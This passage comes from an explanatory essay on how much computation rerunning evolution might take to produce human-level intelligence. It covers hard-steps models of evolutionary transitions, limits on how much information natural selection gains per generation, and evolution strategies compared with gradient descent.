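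The timing of evolutionary steps does not reveal every kind of luck. Shulman and Bostrom imagine that nervous systems evolve quickly and reliably, but that the first design to appear takes over every niche, and that few such designs can ever be extended to human-level intelligence. Most planets would then never reach human-level intelligence, and the few that did would show no delay. Separately, if disasters sometimes wipe out the species that carry an innovation, a successful planet has to finish the remaining steps before the next disaster. This brings the steps closer together in time and leads the model to underestimate their number.

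### How improbable the steps might be

*The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life is Rare* (Snyder-Beattie, Sandberg and colleagues, 2021) fixes the number of transitions and estimates how long each takes on average. The longest version of its model has four transitions: the origin of life 3.8 billion years ago, complex cells 1.8 billion years ago, sexual reproduction 1.2 billion years ago, and human intelligence at about the present. The window for these transitions runs from 4.2 billion years ago to a billion years from now.

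For each transition, they used a prior that gives equal weight to every order of magnitude of the average time, from the doubling time of fast-growing bacteria up to 10^19 years. They then calculated how well each combination of average times predicts the actual dates. They divided this result by the chance that all the transitions finish within the window, because observers exist only on planets where that happens. The table shows how much weight falls on combinations that give an Earth-like planet more than a given chance of producing intelligence.

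| Transitions included | Chance above 1%: before the dates | After | Chance above 10^-24: before the dates | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Life, intelligence | 42% | 2.6% | 94% | 68% |
| Life, complex cells, intelligence | 27% | 0.2% | 84% | 30% |
| Life, complex cells, sex, intelligence | 18% | 0.03% | 71% | 11% |

With four transitions, 89% of the weight is on odds worse than one in 10^24, in which case we would probably be alone in the observable universe.

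The dates rule out fast transitions, since a step that usually takes a million years would not have taken a billion. But they fit an average of 10^12 years as well as one of 10^19, so the spread of the remaining probability depends on the prior. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues calculated that reversing their result, by putting half the probability on a chance above 10%, would require assuming in advance that none of the four transitions takes more than about 4 billion years on average. They consider such a limit unreasonable, though someone who thinks natural selection usually finds a gradual path might disagree.

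A second, independent occurrence of a transition would be much stronger evidence against a long average wait than an earlier date would be. Finding complex cells from three billion years ago would not rule out an average wait of more than a trillion years, but finding that they had evolved twice would rule out extremely long waits. Multicellular life, for example, has evolved more than 40 times. Only the last of the four transitions bears directly on a rerun that starts with neurons, and it covers the 1.2 billion years from sex to humans. The separate evolution of intelligence in octopuses and crows is evidence that part of that period was not extremely difficult, but the calculation leaves this evidence out.

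The formula for P also makes it puzzling that we exist so early. A small red star can last a trillion years. If its planets stayed habitable throughout, each would have 200 times as long as the Earth for intelligence to evolve, and with four hard steps it would be more than a billion times as likely to produce it. We should then expect to find ourselves orbiting such a star in the distant future. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues infer that planets of red stars must be at least 10,000 times less suitable for complex life, which they offer as a prediction astronomers can test.

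Hanson and colleagues explain our early arrival differently in *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (2021). They distinguish quiet alien civilisations from loud ones, which spread through space and visibly change what they occupy. Loud civilisations eventually fill the universe, so a species like ours, which sees no sign of them, has to evolve before they arrive. This deadline makes our early arrival unsurprising even if planets around small stars are habitable. Their model uses the same power law, with n between 3 and 9, and gives a rough density of loud civilisations, which can be used to estimate the odds of one arising per planet.

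### The origin of life

Two recent papers argue that at least the first step, the origin of life, was easy. Geneticists now date the last common ancestor of all living things to 4.2 billion years ago, only about 200 million years after the oceans formed. *Strong Evidence That Abiogenesis Is a Rapid Process on Earth Analogs* (Kipping, 2025) calculates that this early date favours a fast origin of life over a slow one by at least 13 to 1, even after accounting for the fact that a late start would have left no time for humans to evolve. The result depends on a date that may be wrong, and it applies only to planets like the early Earth, which could be rare.

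Whitmire (2025), in *The Abiogenesis Timescale*, rejects Carter's view that life on Earth is no evidence about how easily life begins. He uses the probability of life as it stood before life began, just as we judge whether a coin is fair by how likely three heads were before the tosses. He puts the probability of a fast origin above 0.91, assuming even prior odds and less than a one-in-ten chance of life if the process is slow. This result also depends on treating the Earth as a planet chosen in advance, which is the point that supporters and critics of SSA dispute.

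These results matter to the anchor because, if this step was easy, any remaining improbability lies in fewer steps, and a larger share of it may come after the first neurons.

### Waiting for the right environment

Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2024), in *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*, dispute Carter's assumption that nothing held evolution up. They propose that the Earth's surface was at first unfit for humans and for earlier stages such as complex cells and animals. In their view, each stage followed fairly soon after the environment allowed it, and humans came late because the conditions they need came late. For example, most complex cells and animals need oxygen, which could not build up in the air until it had reacted with the iron dissolved in the oceans. Mills and colleagues offer this as a testable alternative in which there may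 be no hard steps. They don't claim to have refuted the hard-steps model.

People usually identify hard steps by looking for innovations that evolved only once. The five most popular candidates are the origin of life, oxygen-producing photosynthesis, complex cells, multicellular animals and *Homo sapiens*. But an innovation can look unique without being improbable, either because every other lineage that had it died out or because the first lineage to evolve it prevented others from doing so.

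Hanson replied in *Life Without Hard Steps?* that any single step may have been delayed until the environment was suitable, but that this doesn't explain why the gaps between the major steps are roughly equal to one another and to the time the Earth has left. The hard-steps model predicts this pattern, whereas unrelated delays would produce it only by coincidence. He also thinks Mills and colleagues should have explained why the universe looks empty if evolution reliably produces species like ours.

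The even spacing is weaker evidence than Hanson suggests. Mills and colleagues calculate that their five candidates are 0.84 billion years apart on average, with no gap shorter than about half a billion years. Hard steps should fall at random, so some should land close together. If five steps fall at random in a window of 5.5 billion years, all four gaps exceed half a billion years only about 10% of the time. The candidates are, if anything, too evenly spaced for the model, perhaps partly because some researchers used even spacing as a criterion when they chose them.

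Hanson's point about the time left over is harder to answer. If the slow rise of oxygen explains our late arrival, Carter's coincidence is then between the timing of that rise and the lifetime of the Sun, because oxygen could presumably have taken ten million years or a hundred billion to build up. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues also tested a version in which the last two transitions could not begin until there was enough oxygen or vertebrates lived on land. This made fast transitions look much more plausible, but over 60% of the weight stayed on odds below one in 10^12.

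For an engineer, the disagreement is about whether rerunning evolution would take luck or only the right environmental conditions. If animals evolved late because they needed oxygen, a simulation can start with plenty of it and skip the billions of years of waiting.

### Two codes

Prokopenko, Ay and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic bottlenecks in evolution*, think most lists of hard steps miss the two that matter: the genetic code and symbolic language. They call each an algorithmic bottleneck, a transition that must satisfy three conditions at once:

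- Symbols come to stand for something. Three letters of DNA stand for an amino acid, and a word stands for a thing that may not be present.
- Some machinery can read the symbols and act on them.
- The coded information helps to build or maintain the machinery that reads it.

Cells read their genes with molecules that the same genes describe. The code is useless without these molecules, which can't be built without it, so evolution can't perfect one before starting on the other. Prokopenko and colleagues use game theory to argue that such a pair may be stable only if it is approached along a narrow path, and that small disturbances push most populations off that path into simpler arrangements that don't develop further. They present this as a conjecture, which offers a reason the transition might be hard but no estimate of how hard.

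Researchers disagree about whether language fits the description. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues cite the view that language depends on a single mental operation, combining two items into a new unit that can itself be combined, and that this operation might have needed several mutations that were useless separately. Others think language evolved gradually under ordinary selection, as eyes did, in which case it did not depend on a lucky combination of mutations.

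A language threshold, if there was one, is the kind of hard step that would most affect a rerun of evolution, because it comes after the first neurons. A simulated world might fill with animals as clever as crows and stay that way for billions of years. The threshold would matter far less to AI developers, who train language models on text humans have already written. These models don't have to develop a language and a community that understands it at the same time, because they learn from many examples of an existing one. Their fluency shows that a network can learn language without evolution's luck once language exists, but it is little evidence of how likely language was to arise.

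### Converting luck into computation

If one planet in 10^20 produces intelligence, multiplying by the number of reruns raises the estimate from 10^41 FLOP to 10^61. Erdil, who made the energy-based estimate of 10^45 FLOP, pointed out that the hard-steps model implies a method that needs much less computation. The chance of success grows as T^n, so the engineer can run one world for longer instead of starting 10^20 separate worlds. Raising a chance of 10^-20 to near certainty takes about 10^(20/n) times as long.

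The next table compares his rule with the average time from the full formula, assuming all steps are equally hard. The last column multiplies 10^41 by that average.

| Hard steps | Extra time by Erdil's rule | Extra time from the full formula | 10^41 FLOP becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10^20 times | 10^20 times | 10^61 |
| 2 | 10^10 times | 1.4 × 10^10 times | 10^51 |
| 4 | 100,000 times | 180,000 times | 2 × 10^46 |
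| 7 | 700 times | 1,500 times | 10^44 |
| 10 | 100 times | 220 times | 2 × 10^43 |

Continuing a long-running world saves computation because it keeps what has already evolved. It only has to pass the next step, whereas a new planet has to pass every step again. An engineer could also avoid one extremely long simulation by running a thousand copies of the world side by side, waiting for one to pass the next step, and replacing the others with copies of it. This would take about the same total computation and make the wait a thousand times shorter. However, the engineer would have to recognise which copy had passed the step, which is difficult if the important change is an obscure feature of a worm's neurons.

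The figure of 10^-20 matters less than it seems. Erdil took it from Hanson's estimate that expanding civilisations start about a billion light years apart, and estimated that a cube of that size contains about 10^20 planets. Hanson himself summarises his estimate as one such civilisation per million galaxies. A million galaxies like ours have about 3 × 10^17 stars, which suggests somewhat higher odds. The odds for human-level intelligence alone should be higher still, since many intelligent species may never expand.

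In *Implications of the Pessimistic Lower Limit on the Drake Equation*, Baak and Snoek (2026) extend Whitmire's reasoning from life to civilisations. They argue with 99% confidence that our existence rules out odds below about 2.5 × 10^-24 of a civilisation arising on a habitable planet, because otherwise the observable universe would probably contain nobody. This limit fails if the universe is much larger than the part we can see, since civilisations could then exist even at far worse odds. But with seven equally hard steps, moving from 10^-20 to 10^-24 lowers the odds of each step by only about half an order of magnitude.

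The assumption that the steps are equally hard matters much more. Suppose there are four steps, and three of them each take 100 times the length of the window on average. For the total odds to be 10^-20, the fourth must take about 4 × 10^12 times the window. A single long-running world would then need that long, instead of the 180,000 windows in the table. Equal steps are the most favourable case, and as one step comes to dominate, the computation required rises back towards 10^61. We can't infer from the dates which case applies, for the same reason that we can't use picking times to distinguish a lock with four dials from one with five. The correction that fits odds of 10^-20 could therefore be anywhere from 20/n to nearly 20.

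More time also doesn't help when evolution has only one chance to get something right. If the first nervous system to spread is a dead end, running the world for longer won't fix it, and the engineer has to restart from before it spread. If one design in a hundred can be extended to human level, this can increase the computation required by up to two orders of magnitude, whatever the value of n.

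### Which steps a designer can skip

Odds of 10^-20 cover the whole process from a lifeless planet to a civilisation, but 10^41 FLOP covers only the part after neurons evolved. Shulman and Bostrom point out that computers run on electricity, so AI developers don't have to reinvent the molecules that power a cell. Most of the proposed hard steps are irrelevant to building AI for similar reasons.

| Proposed hard step | Rerun from simulated neurons | Model trained on human text |
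|---|---|---|
| Origin of life, genetic code | Skips the chemistry, but needs an artificial genetic code that evolves well | Skips it |
| Photosynthesis, complex cells | Skips them | Skips them |
| Sex | Needs only a programmed rule for mixing genes | Skips it |
| Multicellular animals | Needs bodies, but not their cell biology | Skips them |
| Nervous system that can be extended to human level | Has to find one | Uses an architecture that engineers chose |
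| Language | Has to evolve it, unless engineers supply one | Learns it from examples |

A rerun of evolution that skips the early hard steps still needs a lot of computation for the remaining ones. If the five popular candidates are equally hard and the total odds stay at 10^-20, each step takes about 4,000 windows on average, or 2 × 10^13 years. Only the last, *Homo sapiens*, clearly comes after the first neurons. If every animal nervous system keeps running at Cotra's 10^25 FLOP/s during the wait for that step, the rerun takes nearly 10^46 FLOP. That is five orders of magnitude above her figure of 10^41 FLOP, while Erdil's rule gives four orders of magnitude for five steps. The difference arises mainly because 10^41 FLOP covers only about a ninth of the window, so each extra window with animals in it takes about nine times as much computation.

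An engineer could reduce the computation by simulating only the cleverest species once large brains had appeared, leaving out the worms and insects. If Mills and colleagues are right, there may be no improbable step to wait for, and so no correction to make. If the hard part of becoming human was language, a model trained on text avoids it, although a faithful rerun of evolution would still take the same amount of computation. Such a model could still have an architecture that can't be extended to human-level thought, just as a nervous system can be an evolutionary dead end. Shulman and Bostrom accept this possibility, but they expect people to be better than evolution at switching designs.

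## How much information natural selection gains per generation

People may also search better than evolution because they can learn more from each design they test. A human brain performs about 10^24 FLOP in 30 years, but what the person learns in that time affects which genes become more common only through the number of their surviving children. If that number lies between 0 and 15, it carries at most four bits (answers to yes-or-no questions), and much of it reflects luck rather than genes. A nematode that lives for ten days performs about 10^10 FLOP, and it too affects which genes become more common only through its number of surviving offspring. Gradient descent, by contrast, calculates a separate correction for every parameter.

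Since the 1950s, biologists have tried to calculate how fast a species can adapt when selection works only through births and deaths. Early estimates were about one bit of information per generation, but later ones allow hundreds or thousands of bits under favourable conditions.

### Counting the deaths

In nineteenth-century England, factory smoke killed the pale lichens on tree trunks, and birds began to pick off the pale form of the peppered moth. They could halve the frequency of the more conspicuous form in a day. In *The Cost of Natural Selection* (1957), J. B. S. Haldane pointed out that the species would presumably have died out if ten independent traits had come under selection this strong at once, because only one in 1,024 moths of the original type would have survived.

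Haldane then calculated how many deaths it takes to replace one variant of a gene with a better one. Suppose the old variant has frequency q and its carriers have an extra chance k of dying young. In each generation, selection kills a fraction kq of the population, and q falls by about kq(1 − q). Dividing one by the other gives 1/(1 − q) deaths for each unit of change, so k cancels. Weaker selection kills fewer animals per generation but takes proportionately longer. If the better variant starts at frequency p, the deaths over the whole replacement add up to

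total deaths ÷ population size ≈ −ln p

For a variant that starts in one animal in 10,000, the number of deaths required is 9.2 times the population. Replacing a gene usually takes more deaths in animals with two copies of each gene, between 10 and 100 times the population, and Haldane took 30 as typical. If selection lowers a species' fitness by about 10%, the species can replace one gene every 300 generations. Two species that differ in 1,000 genes would then need at least 300,000 generations to diverge. Haldane thought this agreed with the fossil record.

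Haldane expected his conclusions to need "drastic revision", and other biologists soon revised them. *Natural selection and gene substitution* (Kimura and Crow, 1969) reports the mathematician William Feller's point that the cost may be much lower than Haldane calculated, because he ignored changes in population size. Joseph Felsenstein (1971) argued that the cost comes from a worsening environment. In his account, a useful mutation has no cost in an unchanged environment, and a species that can't sustain the cost of a changing one goes extinct rather than adapting more slowly.

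### From deaths to bits

In *Natural selection as the process of accumulating genetic information in adaptive evolution* (1961), Motoo Kimura converted this cost into an amount of information, measured by how improbable the genetic change would be without selection. For a variant that started at a frequency of one in 10,000, that is log2(10,000), or 13.3 bits. *The contribution of statistical physics to evolutionary biology* (2011) explains that Haldane's 9.2 is the same quantity in different units, though the match holds only for asexual species.

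Kimura assumed that selection lowers fitness by about 0.2 per generation, which gives 0.29 bits per generation. He estimated that selection had gained around 10^8 bits, or 12 megabytes, in the 500 million years since the start of the Cambrian. Those years cover most of the history of nervous systems, so this was in effect an early estimate of how much information selection had gained from all that neural activity.

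In 1995, Robert Worden derived a related limit from the number of offspring. If each pair has N offspring and two survive on average, the species gains at most about log2(N/2) bits per generation, or three bits if N is 16. *A Speed Limit for Evolution* (Worden, 2022) defends this limit and explains that it covers only information that shows in bodies and behaviour. For example, a population gains one bit when it goes from half blue-eyed and half brown-eyed to all blue-eyed.

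All of an animal's traits share this total. If brain design gained a tenth of a bit in each of 100 million generations, it would accumulate 10 million bits, which Worden treats as an approximate ceiling for any animal's brain. The human brain grew rapidly for only about two million years, so he concludes that at most a few per cent of its design is new. This suggests that a human brain needs little new design beyond that of a clever ape, though evolving it could still have required an improbable step.

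Worden also uses the limit to argue against the idea that a single mutation made language possible, but a limit on the average rate doesn't rule out an occasional lucky jump. He supposes that the mutation would have needed 24 bits of new design and that about 2^13 people were breeding at the time, so the chance of anyone having it was 2^13 ÷ 2^24, or about one in 2,000. That is far above one in a billion, the odds below which he says we can dismiss an account. If each generation was a fresh draw, 200,000 years contained about 8,000 draws, and we should expect several successes.

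### Why sex changes the answer

The physicist David MacKay reached a very different result in 1999. In his model, a genome is a row of G switches, each in a good or a bad position, and fitness is the number of good ones. The population doubles each generation, and then the less fit half dies.

With sexual reproduction, the calculation goes as follows:

1. The switches start at random, so the average genome has G/2 good ones, with a standard deviation of ½√G.
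2. Each child takes about half its switches from each parent. The reshuffling keeps the children about as varied as the population was before.
3. The top half of a bell curve lies on average 0.8 standard deviations above the mean, so removing the bottom half adds 0.8 × ½√G = 0.4√G good switches.
4. The survivors mate, which restores most of the variation, and the next generation makes a similar gain.

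With G = 10^8 switches, the first generation gains 4,000 good switches and the next ones gain about 3,000 each. Every switch is in the good position after about 2.5√G generations, or 25,000. Going from random positions to all good ones adds one bit per switch, so the average gain is 4,000 bits per generation.

Without sex, a child is a copy of one parent with m switches flipped at random. Once more than half the switches are good, a flip is more likely to do harm than good. If the fraction of good switches is f, the flips lower the average number of good switches by m(2f − 1). They also create variation, and selection uses it to raise the average by about √m. The best choice of m gives a net gain of 1/(4(2f − 1)) good switches per generation, which is a half when three-quarters of the switches are good and about a quarter when nearly all are. Reaching the point where all the switches are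 good takes about G generations, or 100 million in this example, and selection gains an average of one bit per generation.

The difference arises because two useful mutations in different animals can end up in one descendant only if the animals' descendants can mate. Without sex, the two lineages compete and one of the mutations disappears. Sex also lets a single death remove many bad variants at once. Haldane had doubted that selecting several genes together would reduce the number of deaths needed, but his example was bacteria that reproduce by copying themselves, where the limit does hold.

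Worden calls MacKay's model irrelevant to any living species because it adds up the effects of the switches. A chain of chemical reactions in a cell works only if every enzyme works, so fitness is closer to a product than to a sum, and the parts of an eye depend on one another even more. The model also starts with both versions of every switch common in the population, but in real species good variants usually start out rare, and reshuffling can't supply one that nobody has. Real deaths are also partly accidental, whereas selection in MacKay's model ranks every animal perfectly.

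Worden's own counterexample is a new sense organ that takes 40 bits of design and raises fitness by 20%. Practically no animal would have all 40 bits by chance, so the organ has to evolve in stages. If there are ten stages of four bits, and each stage raises fitness by 2%, then each takes about 130 generations to spread, which gives a rate of 0.03 bits per generation. This is a fair estimate for one organ whose stages have to come in order. A whole species can gain information faster, because in a sexual population many unrelated improvements can spread at the same time.

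### A limit for each animal

Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022), in *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution*, proved a general bound that explains much of the disagreement. They measure information by how far selection shifts the likely outcomes of evolution from what chance alone would produce. If selection fixes n letters of DNA that would otherwise be random, that is 2n bits, because each letter has four possible values. Their bound is

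information gained per generation ≤ k × N × C

where N is the population size and C measures how much fitness varies. The factor k is 1 without sex, and 2 when selection acts on both parents.

The earlier limits lacked the factor N. A population can come close to the full bound only when selection on each gene is weak. Strong selection mostly makes a favoured variant spread faster, but Hledík and colleagues count only the change in where the population ends up. In the extreme case, where only carriers of the variant can breed, the gain falls to one bit per unit of C, as in the older calculations.

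For a population of 10,000 with k = 2 and C = 0.03, the bound is 600 bits per generation. At that rate, a million generations could accumulate enough information to fill a tenth of the human genome. Hledík and colleagues doubt that this much accumulated, because some selection was probably strong and changing conditions may have undone earlier gains.

The bound also explains a puzzle from 2007. In *Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound*, Eliezer Yudkowsky argued from a limit of about one bit per generation that the human genome could hold only 25 megabytes of meaningful information. A short program simulating a sexual population did not match his argument. Wei Dai rewrote the program and found that the information a population could maintain grew as the inverse square of the mutation rate, which would allow the whole genome to be meaningful. Hledík and colleagues derive the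 same relationship for populations with many mutations per generation, and credit Chris Watkins with finding it earlier.

The gain per animal is what matters for the evolution anchor, because an engineer who reran evolution would have to simulate every animal. Dividing the bound by N gives k × C, which is 0.06 bits per animal in the example above. Doubling the population doubles both the maximum gain and the computation. In a species with 16 offspring per pair, C could not exceed three bits even if selection were as strong as possible. This is the same number as Worden's limit, but it applies to each choice of a parent instead of to the whole species.

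Researchers still don't agree on what to count as information gained by natural selection. *How can we measure the information created by natural selection?* (2025) proposes a measure called reproductive information, based on how much one can infer about the environment from organisms and vice versa. This measure could also cover selection between groups, which measures based on individuals leave out.

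### The genome against 10^41 FLOP

The human genome has about 3 × 10^9 letters at two bits each, so it can hold at most 6 × 10^9 bits. Less than 15% of it is under detectable selection, which leaves at most 9 × 10^8 bits, and probably fewer because different sequences can often serve the same function. The table shows Cotra's total divided by this figure and by others.

| What the bits describe | Bits | FLOP per bit |
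|---|---|---|
| Every letter of the human genome | 6 × 10^9 | 2 × 10^31 |
| Letters under detectable selection | 9 × 10^8 | 10^32 |
| Kimura's gain since the Cambrian | 10^8 | 10^33 |
| Worden's ceiling for brain design | 10^7 | 10^34 |

Almost none of what nervous systems computed over evolutionary history was recorded in our genes. Each bit of the functional genome corresponds to 10^32 FLOP, about 100,000 times the computation used to train GPT-6 Astra.

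But this ratio divides the computation of all animals by the information in one species, so it doesn't measure the computation needed to gain one bit. Worms and beetles have genomes of their own. Using the 10^35 FLOP assumed earlier for populations in the human line lowers the ratio to 10^26 FLOP per bit. Selection also gained fewer than 9 × 10^8 bits over the period the computation covers, because much of the functional genome runs basic cell chemistry that is older than neurons. And much selection only preserves information a species already has. Hledík and colleagues find that this maintenance continues even after the information stops growing, so much of the computation could have added almost no information.

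The limits on selection don't explain why the tally is so large either. Suppose a search tested human-sized brains for 30 years each, at 10^24 FLOP per test. At three bits per test, gaining 9 × 10^8 bits would take 3 × 10^32 FLOP. At 0.06 bits per test, it would take about 10^34, which is still millions of times less than 10^41. These are minimums, and a real search could need far more, because the number of bits in a design doesn't determine how hard it is to find. In the Avida experiments, for example, the hardest operation evolved only when simpler ones were also rewarded.

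### Evolution as an algorithm

Computer scientists study this difficulty by looking at how the number of steps in a search grows with the size of the problem. Growth is polynomial if a problem with n parts takes, for example, n^3 steps, so 100 parts take a million steps. Growth is exponential if the problem takes 2^n steps, as in Moravec's example of the switches, because each added part doubles the number of steps. With 100 parts, that is 2^100 steps.

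In *There's plenty of time for evolution* (2010), Herbert Wilf and Warren Ewens compared evolution to guessing a long word when someone confirms each correct letter, so that only the wrong ones need another guess. A word of 20,000 letters from a 40-letter alphabet takes about 400 rounds, while guessing the whole word at once would take around 40^20,000 tries. This answers the claim that evolution had too little time because it had to find every part at once. But it assumes, even more strongly than MacKay did, that selection can act on each improvement separately.

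*The Time Scale of Evolutionary Innovation* (2014), by Krishnendu Chatterjee and colleagues, models populations searching for a target DNA sequence of L letters when selection has no effect until they are close to it. The expected time to find it grows exponentially with L, even if selection starts to help once half the letters are right. This is because a random sequence matches only about a quarter of the target's letters, and the chance of drifting from a quarter to a half shrinks exponentially as the sequence gets longer.

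The search needs far fewer attempts if the population keeps getting fresh starts near the target. Gene duplication can provide these by making spare copies of a gene that is already almost right. If each copy starts k changes away, the number of attempts grows only as L^(k+1). For 1,000 letters and two changes, that is a billion, which a large population of bacteria can supply. However, the population must already have a suitable gene to copy.

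Leslie Valiant's *Evolvability* (2009) examines what selection can achieve in general. Valiant calls a behaviour evolvable if a population of reasonable size can come close to it in a polynomial number of generations, with selection based only on how well each variant performs over a limited set of experiences. Vitaly Feldman proved that this is equivalent to a restricted form of learning, in which the learner receives only a measure of how well each guess agrees with the right answers on average, not individual examples.

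The restriction can be severe. Suppose the right response depends on whether an odd number of certain switches are on, and the animal doesn't know which switches count. If every combination of switches is equally common, a variant that gets even one switch wrong responds correctly exactly half the time, so selection can't favor any variant until one is completely correct. A learner that can see individual examples can solve the problem with simple algebra from roughly as many examples as there are switches. For such problems the search gain would be enormous, but nobody has shown that intelligence resembles them, and the range of partly intelligent animals suggests that it doesn't.

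Artem Kaznatcheev showed in *Computational complexity as an ultimate constraint on evolution* (2019) that when the effects of genes depend on one another, a population may need exponentially many steps to reach a design that no small change can improve. In the hardest cases, under a standard assumption in complexity theory, no evolutionary process can reach such a design quickly. A population in this position can keep improving indefinitely. The human brain may therefore be far from the best design available to evolution, and an engineer has to match only the brain.

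Richard Watson and Eörs Szathmáry are more optimistic. *How can evolution learn?* (2016) argues that selection changes both genes and how they interact during growth. If two features often succeed together, selection can strengthen the links between the genes behind them, much as a simple neural network stores associations. Later mutations then tend to change both features together, and can produce useful new combinations. Baum's examples of the eye gene and the self-adjusting limb fit this view. The effect helps only when new environments have something in common with old ones, and much of the evidence comes from simulated gene networks.

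### A poor search, or a good one for its circumstances

Natural selection is arguably inefficient because it discards nearly all the information an animal's life could provide. A parent's genes don't contain what it learned, and mutations occur regardless of whether they would help. An engineer can avoid many of these losses, for instance by copying a trained model instead of training each new one from scratch.

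Natural selection had to work without information about why an animal failed or any way to calculate which change would help. *Natural selection maximizes Fisher information* (Frank, 2009) argues that selection maximises the information about the environment that a population captures, using a standard statistical measure of how precisely an unknown quantity can be estimated from data. With sex and weak selection on many genes, a population can also gain information far faster than Haldane or Kimura thought possible. But these results concern how selection sorts a population's existing variants, whereas an engineer can also choose which new variants to try.

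The bound on natural selection also applies to an engineer who breeds programs and keeps the highest scorers. Hledík and colleagues note that, in this case, the number of programs tested can serve as the measure of resources used. A large gain in search efficiency is therefore most plausible for methods that use more than a single score from each test.

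## Evolution strategies compared with gradient descent

Evolution strategies get only a single score from each test, while gradient descent gets far more information. Training the same kind of network with both methods gives a rough idea of how much that extra information helps. In one experiment that trained a randomly initialised network on correct answers, evolution strategies needed about 90,000 times as much computation per update to come close to gradient descent. When used to fine-tune language models that gradient descent had already trained, they have sometimes needed no more computation than competing methods.

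### Estimating a gradient from scores

The gradient of a score is a list with one number for each parameter, which gives how fast the score rises as that parameter increases. Evolution strategies estimate this list without looking inside the model. Most later work builds on the version in Salimans, Ho and colleagues (2017), *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning*. If θ stands for the model's parameters, each update has four steps:

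1. Draw n lists of random numbers, ε_1 to ε_n. Each has one number per parameter, from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.
2. Make n copies of the model and add σ × ε_i to the parameters of copy i, where σ is a small number that sets the size of the changes.
3. Run each copy on the task and record its score, F_i.
4. Discard the copies and move the original model, with step size α:

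θ ← θ + α × (F_1 ε_1 + F_2 ε_2 + … + F_n ε_n) ÷ (nσ)

Copies that score above average pull the model towards their own random changes, and copies that score below average push it away.

The average update follows the true gradient, g, when σ is small. Copy i then scores about F(θ) + σ(g · ε_i), where g · ε_i is the sum of each slope times its matching random number. The F(θ) part averages out because each random number is as likely to be negative as positive. In the other part, the random numbers for different parameters also cancel, leaving only g. *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues, 2025) proved that for a broad class of scores, the average update approaches the ordinary gradient as models grow, provided σ shrinks faster than 1/√d, where d is the number of parameters.

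Suppose a model has two parameters and a score of 10. The score rises by 3 per unit of the first parameter and by 1 per unit of the second. Let σ be 0.1 and, for simplicity, let each random number be +1 or −1.

| Trial | ε | Score | Change in score ÷ σ | Multiplied by ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (+1, +1) | 10.4 | 4 | (4, 4) |
| 2 | (+1, −1) | 10.2 | 2 | (2, −2) |
| Average | | | | (3, 1) |

The average is exactly the gradient. The table uses the change in score because, with so few trials, the starting score F(θ) would not cancel by itself. Salimans and colleagues solved this problem by running mirrored pairs, one copy with ε and one with −ε, so that F(θ) cancels when one score is subtracted from the other.

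### The price of each extra parameter

Backpropagation, the method that gradient descent uses to calculate gradients, finds the slopes for all parameters at once. It runs the network forward and stores the signal that enters each parameter. Then it works backwards from the error at the output and calculates how much each neuron contributed. The slope for a parameter is the signal that entered it times the error at the neuron it leads to. Each parameter takes part in about one multiplication on the way forward and two on the way back, so the full gradient takes about as much computation as three forward runs, whatever the network's size. This fits the estimate by Salimans and colleagues that skipping backpropagation saves about two-thirds of the computation.

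A pair of trials, by contrast, gives one number about one random direction. An estimate from n mirrored pairs consists of the true gradient plus noise, and the squared length of the noise is about d/n times that of the gradient. The correlation between the estimate and the true gradient is therefore about

√(n ÷ (n + d))

With 100 pairs, this is 10% for a model with 10,000 parameters and 1% for a model with a million.

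Theorems about the whole of training give a similar answer. According to Salimans and colleagues, Yurii Nesterov and Vladimir Spokoiny proved in 2011 that the number of steps grows in proportion to d for general problems in which the score need not change smoothly. Duchi, Jordan and colleagues (2013), in *Optimal rates for zero-order convex optimization*, studied convex problems, in which the error forms a bowl with no false bottoms. Let R be the size of the region that contains the best parameters, and G the typical size of the gradient. Leaving out constant factors, the remaining error after k steps is at most

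- RG ÷ √k with full gradients
- RG√d ÷ √k with pairs of scores

Suppose RG is 1, the target error is 0.1 and the model has 10,000 parameters. A method that uses full gradients needs about 100 steps, while one that uses pairs of scores needs about a million, which is more by a factor of d, the number of parameters. Duchi and colleagues also proved that, apart from constant and logarithmic factors, no method that uses noisy pairs of scores can do better on every convex problem.

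Noise matters because a single exact score can carry information about many parameters at once. Suppose a score rises by 3, 1 and 4 for each unit increase in three parameters respectively, and we know only that these slopes are whole numbers below ten. Raising the parameters by 1, 10 and 100 raises the score by 3 + 10 + 400 = 413, and the digits reveal all three slopes. *Near-Optimal Lower Bounds for Randomized Algorithms in Exact Value Zeroth-Order Convex Optimization* (2026) describes earlier results on exact scores as limited, and examines whether extra parameters necessarily require more evaluations in that setting too. Natural selection can't use this method, since an animal's number of offspring depends heavily on luck.

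Zhang, Clune and Stanley (2017), in *On the Relationship Between the OpenAI Evolution Strategy and Stochastic Gradient Descent*, measured the correlation directly. They trained a network with about 3.3 million parameters to recognise handwritten digits from the MNIST image collection, and calculated the true gradient at every update for comparison. The estimate's correlation with the true gradient was 3.9% with 10,000 trials per update and 20% with about 274,000. The formula gives both percentages if the trials came in mirrored pairs.

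After 2,000 updates with 10,000 trials each, the network classified 97.0% of test images correctly, compared with 98.7% for gradient descent. The gap is smaller than one might expect from a correlation of 3.9%. One reason is that the gradients used in gradient descent are also noisy. Gradients from two random batches of 50 images had a correlation of only 39%.

Longer runs with more trials would have taken too much computation, so Zhang and colleagues imitated them by adding random noise to true gradients until the correlation matched. When they checked this method against a real run, the learning curves were almost identical. After 40,000 updates, the predicted accuracy was 98.4% at a correlation of 4% and 99.0% at 20%, compared with 99.1% for gradient descent. Nearly matching gradient descent would therefore take 274,000 forward runs per update instead of the equivalent of three, or about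 90,000 times as much computation. That factor is still only about a thirtieth of the number of parameters.

### When few directions matter

Adding parameters doesn't always make a problem harder. Salimans and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts a number from several measurements. Listing every measurement twice doubles the number of parameters but gives the model nothing new to learn, and evolution strategies behave exactly as before if we halve σ and the step size.

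The number of steps evolution strategies need can depend on the number of directions in which a change affects the score. When few directions matter, most of the noise in the estimate moves the model in directions that make no difference, so the model can take larger steps without harm. If only 100 directions out of a billion matter, and they matter equally, evolution strategies need roughly 100 times as many steps as gradient descent instead of a billion times as many.

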